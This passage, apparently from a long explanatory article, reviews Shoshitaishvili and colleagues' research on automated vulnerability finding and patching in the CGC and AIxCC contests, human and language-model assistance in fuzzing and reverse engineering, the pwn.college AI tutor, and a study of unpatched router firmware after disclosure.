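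The contest systems still missed some of the easy flaws, often for mundane reasons. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up more than 20 gigabytes and could exhaust a machine's disk or memory. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input a single time discarded a valid proof. Zhang and colleagues judge that Shellphish over-engineered its system and made it less reliable, and also mention a configuration problem.

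Language models extended what the systems could find. The finalists proved the existence of 22 flaws that the parallel fuzzer missed, including some that required a valid PDF or spreadsheet file. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks about a recent code change, which gave the system a rough location to search.

### The two contests compared

Zhang and colleagues name the target software and the supply of language models as the main differences between the contests.

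| | CGC final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Binaries written for DECREE | Open-source C and Java projects, mostly with inserted flaws |
| Task | Exploit rivals' services and protect one's own | Prove and patch flaws, judge warnings, link findings |
| Main tools | Fuzzing, symbolic execution, general hardening | Fuzzing, program analysis, language models |
| Opponents | Six systems attacking and patching | None directly; six systems working on the same tasks |
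| Shellphish's result | Third of seven, 254,452 points | Fifth of seven, 135.9 points |

The scores are on different scales, and the fields of competitors were different, so the two placings cannot show whether Shellphish's methods improved.

Under the 2016 scoring rules, a system that stopped working kept collecting points for services that nobody attacked. In 2025 it earned no further points, which made reliability far more valuable.

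The AIxCC rules were lenient towards bad patches. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of ARTIPHISHELL's patches at 100%, though they attribute this partly to strict filtering and partly to which projects it happened to patch. Theori's system came third in the competition with 32% accuracy, and Fuzzing Brain's came fourth with 23%. Most of their bad patches came in bursts on one or two projects, which limited the penalty. A software maintainer would probably have preferred fewer patches that all worked, since every bad one takes time to review.

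### Fuzzing annotations and root-cause repair

In 2026, Shoshitaishvili and his colleagues published closer studies of two problems that ARTIPHISHELL had tried to solve. The first was how to guide a fuzzer when reaching new code is a poor measure of progress. ARTIPHISHELL was the only finalist to have language models write annotations to do this. An annotation is a line of source code that reports a value to the fuzzer. The fuzzer then keeps inputs that produce new values. In the four-byte example, an annotation could report the number of correct bytes. The fuzzer would keep a message with three correct bytes and soon find the fourth.

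In *AIJon*, Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had a language model annotate the game Super Mario Bros., in which the fuzzer's task was to complete levels. On the 18 levels the fuzzer completed, the model's annotations worked about as well as those by human experts. The researchers then selected 72 flaws from Magma, a collection of real programs with inserted flaws, whose code an ordinary fuzzer, AFL++, could reach. In ten 24-hour runs, AFL++ triggered 38 of them without annotations, 34 with the model's annotations and 37 with human ones.

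The differences are too small to show that annotations do harm, but the test favoured annotations because the researchers told the model which functions contained the flaws. A contest system would have to find those functions itself. The results with human annotations suggest that the quality of the model's annotations was not the main problem. Annotations can make a fuzzer spend too long in one place. With human annotations, the fuzzer reached one flaw in the image library LibTIFF about 4 million times before triggering it, then nearly 60 million more times by the end of the day. The researchers also tried annotating one flaw at a time in the database SQLite, but this did not consistently help.

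The second problem was patches that stop a crash without removing its cause. Of 53 Claude Code patches that passed the automatic checks in the AIxCC study, 20 failed when people reviewed them. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) presents Kumushi, a system designed to find the cause first. Kumushi fuzzes the original crashing input for up to 12 hours to find other inputs that crash the program, and records which functions run each time. It combines these records with the crash report and static analysis to rank the functions by how likely they are to contain the cause, then gives the top 20 to an AI agent that writes the patch.

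The researchers compared Kumushi with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, using the same language model in both. Kumushi produced 152 patches that passed automatic checks, and Codex produced 153. Reviewers who did not know which tool had written each patch then compared the 144 pairs in which both had passed. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the two equal in 37.

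In one case, a malformed audio file made a program write past the end of a buffer. Codex identified that the program should reject the file while reading the header, but then dropped most of that check and guarded the individual writes instead. Kumushi put the full check in the code that reads the header.

Kumushi's advantage may not come entirely from its search for the cause, because its instructions also included advice on writing good patches, and Codex's did not. Its model use also cost more, averaging $4.02 per flaw against $0.86 for Codex. Kumushi needed 12 hours of fuzzing for each flaw, so it could not have run in this form in AIxCC, where tasks lasted 6 or 12 hours.

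Kumushi also depends on evidence that connects a crash to its cause. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, a mistake in the compiler produced faulty instructions that caused a crash only when the program ran. Kumushi found no link back to the compiler and only blocked the crash. Codex wrote its own tool to decode the instructions, traced the error to the compiler and fixed it there.

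## Studies of people working with machines, and his public views on AI

The 2016 and 2025 contests barred people from helping the machines. When machines played alongside human teams at DEF CON in 2016, the machines often could not determine a program's purpose, so they failed to produce the inputs needed to reach its flaw. They did surprisingly well when people suggested inputs.

### HaCRS: the machine hands out the work

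*Rise of the HaCRS* describes a system that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built around that observation. They divide an analysis into three roles: deciding what to do, doing it, and judging the results. An analyst who sets up a fuzzer and then studies its crashes takes the first and third roles and leaves the second to the computer. In HaCRS, an extension of Mechanical Phish, the computer takes the first and third roles, and people help with the second. When the automated tools get stuck on a program, HaCRS sends out a "tasklet", a small job that a person can do without knowledge of security.

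In the experiments, workers always had to type something that made the program run code nobody had reached yet. They saw a short description of the program, records of earlier sessions and a terminal. HaCRS also suggested words to try and listed messages that the program could print but had not printed yet. With these hints, people produced about twice as many useful inputs before running out of ideas when the program had an understandable purpose, and nearly three times as many when it did not. HaCRS gave each new input to the fuzzer to vary, and showed it to other workers.

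Just over 300 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, along with five computer science undergraduates. The researchers used 85 of the 250 CGC programs, choosing those a person could operate by typing text.

| Method | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution (Driller) | 36 | 45% |
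| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

Human help raised the number of flaws found from 36 under full automation to 56, a gain of 55%. People alone reached slightly more code than the fuzzer but crashed only one program, which suggests that they helped mainly by getting the fuzzer into parts of a program it could not reach by itself.

One of the programs took pizza orders and expected the crust, cheese and toppings in that order. Workers reached 52% of its code, and the automated tools reached 19%. Another program stored song lyrics and rejected certain words, and entering enough near-misspellings of those words triggered its flaw. It printed a depressing message when it started, which prompted workers to type banned words. A fuzzer that started from their inputs triggered the flaw within an hour, while one that started from machine-made inputs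 did not. But on six programs that required technical knowledge and had no everyday meaning, people added nothing to what the fuzzer reached, whereas symbolic execution more than doubled it.

The team spent about $2,000 on Mechanical Turk across all its experiments, or at most $100 for each extra flaw found. The 55% gain probably would not apply to the programs it left out, many of which exchange data that a person cannot read.

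### Reverse engineering with a language model

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and seven colleagues, including Shoshitaishvili, studied people who did this with help from a language model. Here the person was in charge and decided when to ask the model.

The 48 participants were 24 self-described novices, who averaged two years' experience, and 24 self-described experts, who averaged six. Each analysed two small programs written for the study, a server and an encrypted file manager, and could use a language model for one of them, chosen at random. They worked in IDA Pro, a standard tool that turns machine code back into something like source code. A plugin let them ask the model to summarise a function, rename it, look for vulnerabilities in it or answer questions. They could read the programs but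 not run them. Afterwards they explained in writing how to obtain the flag, and two researchers scored each explanation out of eight. The main measure was points per minute.

Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with the model and 0.04 without it, which Basque and colleagues calculate as a 98.55% improvement. The size of this gain is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the novices' average without the model is 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. Experts did not improve significantly. There was also no significant difference between novices with the model and experts, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

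The model was most useful on standard algorithms. With it, experts worked through four such functions more than twice as fast, but they took more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. The model also named standard algorithms correctly 85% of the time, versus 66% for people, but did no better than people on other functions.

The model did worst when participants asked it to find vulnerabilities. Three of them described a nonexistent buffer overflow that the model had suggested, and each spent more than twice the average time on the function in question. Participants asked for vulnerabilities in only 34 of their 1,517 requests to the model, but those who did so more often tended to understand the program less.

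Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the programs better, while names inserted by the model had no such link. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a theory about the code. Alternatively, people who already understand a program may find its parts easier to name.

### Whether the 2017 division of labour still holds

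It holds only in part. HaCRS paid people to write inputs that made sense to a program, a job that most AIxCC finalists gave to language models. A model can presumably put inputs in a sensible order, such as crust before cheese, and it is available at any hour. Neither study compared a model with the Mechanical Turk workers on the same programs, so it is unclear which would find more flaws.

Like HaCRS, ARTIPHISHELL directs the work and requests help when its fuzzer gets stuck, but it gets that help from a model instead of people.

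People now seem more useful for judging results, a task that HaCRS gave to the computer. Judging was easy in HaCRS because a program either crashes or does not. Patches are harder to judge, and in the AIxCC study many patches that passed the automatic checks failed human review. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had already proposed in 2017 that people could help verify patches.

The finding that experts gain little may also be out of date. Participants in the 2026 study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered questions about one function at a time. An agent that could run the program might have tested the supposed buffer overflow before reporting it. The agents in ExploitGym wrote working exploits without human help.

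### pwn.college and its AI tutor

HaCRS was partly a response to the shortage of experts, and Shoshitaishvili has also tried to train more of them. He and Connor Nelson created pwn.college, a free platform that prepares beginners for simple CTFs. Students watch lectures and then practise on challenges, each set in a small Linux system with a hidden flag. Arizona State uses the platform for two courses, and anyone else can join. Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Cybersecurity Education* that more than 50,000 people solved at least one challenge in the platform's first five years.

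In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), Tompkins, Wasinger and nine colleagues, including Shoshitaishvili, followed 309 of the 720 students in a 15-week course on the platform in spring 2025. The students could consult a tutor based on GPT-4o, which could read their terminal and latest file but had no access to solutions. It was instructed to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Students sent it 142,526 messages and asked outright for the solution in only 3.5% of them.

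The researchers sorted the conversations into three styles. Short conversations had at most three messages from the student. In longer "proactive" conversations, students asked specific questions about their own attempts. In "reactive" ones, they mostly pasted in code and error messages and waited for the tutor to find the problem. Students completed the challenge in 94.6% of short conversations, 90.7% of proactive ones and 87.5% of reactive ones. The gap between proactive and reactive conversations grew from less than one percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last, which covered memory corruption.

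These numbers compare some conversations with others and leave out students who worked without the tutor, so they do not show that it helped. Tompkins and colleagues could not show that it affected grades relative to other resources. The numbers also do not show that asking better questions leads to success. A student who has almost solved a challenge may need only one quick answer, while a student who is lost may paste in one error after another, so the student's difficulties could explain both the style of the questions and the failure. The difference between proactive and reactive conversations was statistically significant only on average across all nine modules, not in any single one.

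Completing a challenge does not prove that a student has learned, either. Tompkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse on exams taken without it than students who had never had access.

About half of the 293 students in the survey analysis agreed that the tutor helped them complete challenges. Most of those who compared it with human teaching assistants rated it worse. As the course went on, 168 students stopped using it or used it less, and 77 of them blamed its poor help with harder challenges. A newer model might do better on those.

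Students whose long conversations were more often proactive trusted the tutor less. Basque and colleagues found something similar among reverse engineers. Those who regularly used language models for reverse engineering consulted them about 20 times per challenge, compared with about 35 times for the others.

### His statements on AI agents, and SynSec

"Like it or not, agentic AI is here," Shoshitaishvili said in *When hackers are no longer human*, an ASU News article from May 2026. He said attackers would not hesitate to use it, and academic researchers who failed to explore it would be left behind. He added that the role of human researchers may shift from solving problems directly to "orchestration, interpretation and supervision". The university's news service published these remarks to announce a conference he was organising, so he had a reason to stress the subject's urgency.

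The ExploitGym results support his first point. His prediction about researchers is harder to assess. It nearly reverses the roles in HaCRS, where the computer orchestrated the work and people solved small pieces of the problem. People may not keep the orchestrating role for long, since Mechanical Phish and the AIxCC finalists already directed their own work. The evidence that people will still be needed as supervisors is better, and it includes the faulty patches that only human reviewers caught.

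The Conference of Synthetic Security Research (SynSec) was meant to test how far AI could take over research. The organisers scheduled it for 22 and 23 October 2026 in Scottsdale, Arizona. Under the plan announced in May, every paper in the main track had to list an AI as first author, and an AI would generate some of the talks. Authors had to document what the AI and people each contributed.

AI reviewers would decide which papers to accept, while a "shadow" committee of human experts reviewed the same papers for comparison. The organisers promised to publish the accepted papers with their source files and the AI reviewers' reasoning.

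The comparison could show how often AI and human reviewers agree. But the organisers would need a second human committee to tell whether the AI reviewers disagreed with people more than people disagree with each other. Even close agreement would not show that the accepted papers were correct.

### Whether studying attacks helps defenders

Shoshitaishvili has long argued that defenders need to understand how human attackers break systems, and his case for studying AI attackers extends that argument. ASU News reports that he once traced the idea to Eugène-François Vidocq, a French criminal turned detective who trained former thieves to catch thieves. pwn.college is based on the same idea.

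One objection to this work is that attackers can learn from it too. In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) quote the French scientist Réaumur, who feared that explaining the weaknesses of locks meant "giving lessons to the thieves". The objection applies to Shoshitaishvili's work because he and his colleagues released angr and Mechanical Phish for anyone to use.

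The usual reply is that attackers will look for flaws anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. This argument is persuasive only if defenders fix the flaws researchers find. Tay and ten colleagues, including Shoshitaishvili, examined whether router and camera makers do so.

Normally, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, waits for a period such as 45 or 90 days, and then tells the public. Details of the flaw, and often a working exploit, also become public. Tay and colleagues collected or wrote exploits for 54 published flaws and ran them on 3,569 versions of the built-in software, or firmware, of 566 device models from eight manufacturers. They used an emulator, so they did not need the devices.

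They found 467 combinations of a device model and a publicly available exploit that worked on it. In 422 of these, nobody had publicly reported that the model was affected. The 422 combinations involved 290 models, 181 of which were vulnerable even with the latest firmware. An internet scan found about 1.04 million devices of those 181 models online.

Some of the 422 are probably errors. When the researchers checked 60 by hand, 47 were correct, which suggests a true total of about 330. Nine of the other 13 were genuine crashes from a different flaw. Some of the exploits require a login, so a stranger could not necessarily use them on every device in the scan. But the researchers could not emulate most of the firmware they collected, and the scan would have missed many devices behind home networks, so they may have undercounted the vulnerable devices.

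Manufacturers acknowledged 107 combinations of device and flaw, including some that the researchers could not test, but patched only about half. Of the 53 they did not patch, 39 involved models they no longer supported. One flaw that a researcher reported in Netgear routers may have affected as many as 15 models, but Netgear patched only one of them.

This weakens the defensive reply, but it does not show that researchers should keep flaws secret. Tay and colleagues do not argue for secrecy, and they counted vulnerable devices without measuring how many attacks used the published exploits or how many attackers would have found the flaws on their own. Their study is also offensive research that helps defenders, because running known exploits on other models revealed risks that owners could not otherwise have learned about. Of 41 exploits that worked on at least one unsupported model, 13 also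 worked on a model that was still supported. Manufacturers could run the same test on every model they sell before a flaw becomes public.

Finding flaws faster could make matters worse if repairs do not speed up too. Suppose researchers publish 100 flaws a year and manufacturers fix 50. If AI doubles the number published and manufacturers still fix 50, the number left unfixed each year triples, from 50 to 150. Systems like those in AIxCC could help by writing patches as well as finding flaws. But they worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can repair. A router's manufacturer has to release new firmware for each model, and the router's owner has to install it.

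Automatic patching would also do little for devices that manufacturers have abandoned. Tay and colleagues found that the number of exploits that worked on a model kept rising after support ended and began to level off only after three or four years. They recommend that manufacturers phase out support instead of ending it on a single date.
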